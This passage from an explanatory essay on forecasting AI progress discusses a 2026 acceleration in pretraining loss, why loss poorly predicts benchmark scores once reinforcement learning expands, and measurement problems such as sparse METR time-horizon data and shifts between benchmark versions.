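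The trend in training loss changed just as abruptly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) used OpenAI's loss figures for 13 base models (AI models before the later stages of training), all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. Extending the old trend for a year past that date would have overestimated the loss by 0.134, equal to about six years of progress at the old rate.

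It is less clear how much of this speed-up is real and will last. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an AI-written news summary, reports that METR puts it at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI had little held-out data and that the figures may not account for a tokenizer change that began with GPT-4o. That change came well before 2026, so it could have distorted the earlier slope but would not by itself produce a bend in February. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. If so, the steep decline may be temporary, and news about the company was a better warning of it than any of its old scores.

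A predictor that uses compute instead of the date would have missed only the part of the fall that extra compute didn't cause. But even a perfect forecast of loss leaves out part of what determines a benchmark score. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, which teaches AI models to write code and solve science problems. A curve from loss to score, fitted before developers expanded reinforcement learning, would have given the wrong scores for later AI models with the same loss. Epoch AI found that on three of four measures of capability, two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, best predicted unseen data. Progress was two to three times faster on the reasoning line. Nobody outside the developers could have fitted that line before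 September 2024, because no reasoning models were public.

### When the benchmark changes

The measurements also change over time. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) audits the public data available for forecasting AI milestones, covering 62 AI systems up to August 2026. Costa selected the systems, so the proportions don't describe all AI systems, but the gaps are large. Only seven systems have both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. None of the 35 open-weight systems has a METR horizon, and none of the closed systems from 2026 has a compute estimate. An analyst relating compute to time horizon therefore has only seven data points, mostly from older systems, and rerunning METR's tasks on those systems would not add more.

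Of the 71 quantitative results in the audit, 52 came from METR's time-horizon work. These share tasks, scoring and a fitting method, so a fault in any of the three could affect all 52. Results from an independent evaluator using different tasks would provide a better check than another 52 results from METR.

Costa also compared the horizons of seven systems on versions 1.0 and 1.1 of METR's suite. On a log scale, the slope of the new horizons against the old ones was 1.206 (95% interval 1.021 to 1.390), so a system with twice another's horizon on version 1.0 would typically have 2.3 times its horizon on version 1.1. Anyone who joined the two series without adjustment could mistake the change of version for faster progress. Multiplying all the old horizons by one constant wouldn't fix this, because the slope differs from 1. The calculation treats the old horizons as exact, and random errors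 in them would tend to make the estimated slope too low.

Two benchmarks can appear to differ by a constant on one scale but not on another. For six systems tested on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, the slope relating the two sets of scores was 0.98 on the log-odds scale, close to the 1 expected for a constant difference, but 1.31 in percentage points. With only six systems, the test had little power to detect small or moderate departures from 1.

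Evaluators can use old AI models for this problem if they run them on both the old and new versions. Costa recommends choosing these models in advance to cover the whole range of earlier scores. If their scores were as noisy and as spread out as those of the systems in the audit, an evaluator would need about 31 models to detect a 10% departure from a slope of 1 between METR's two versions.
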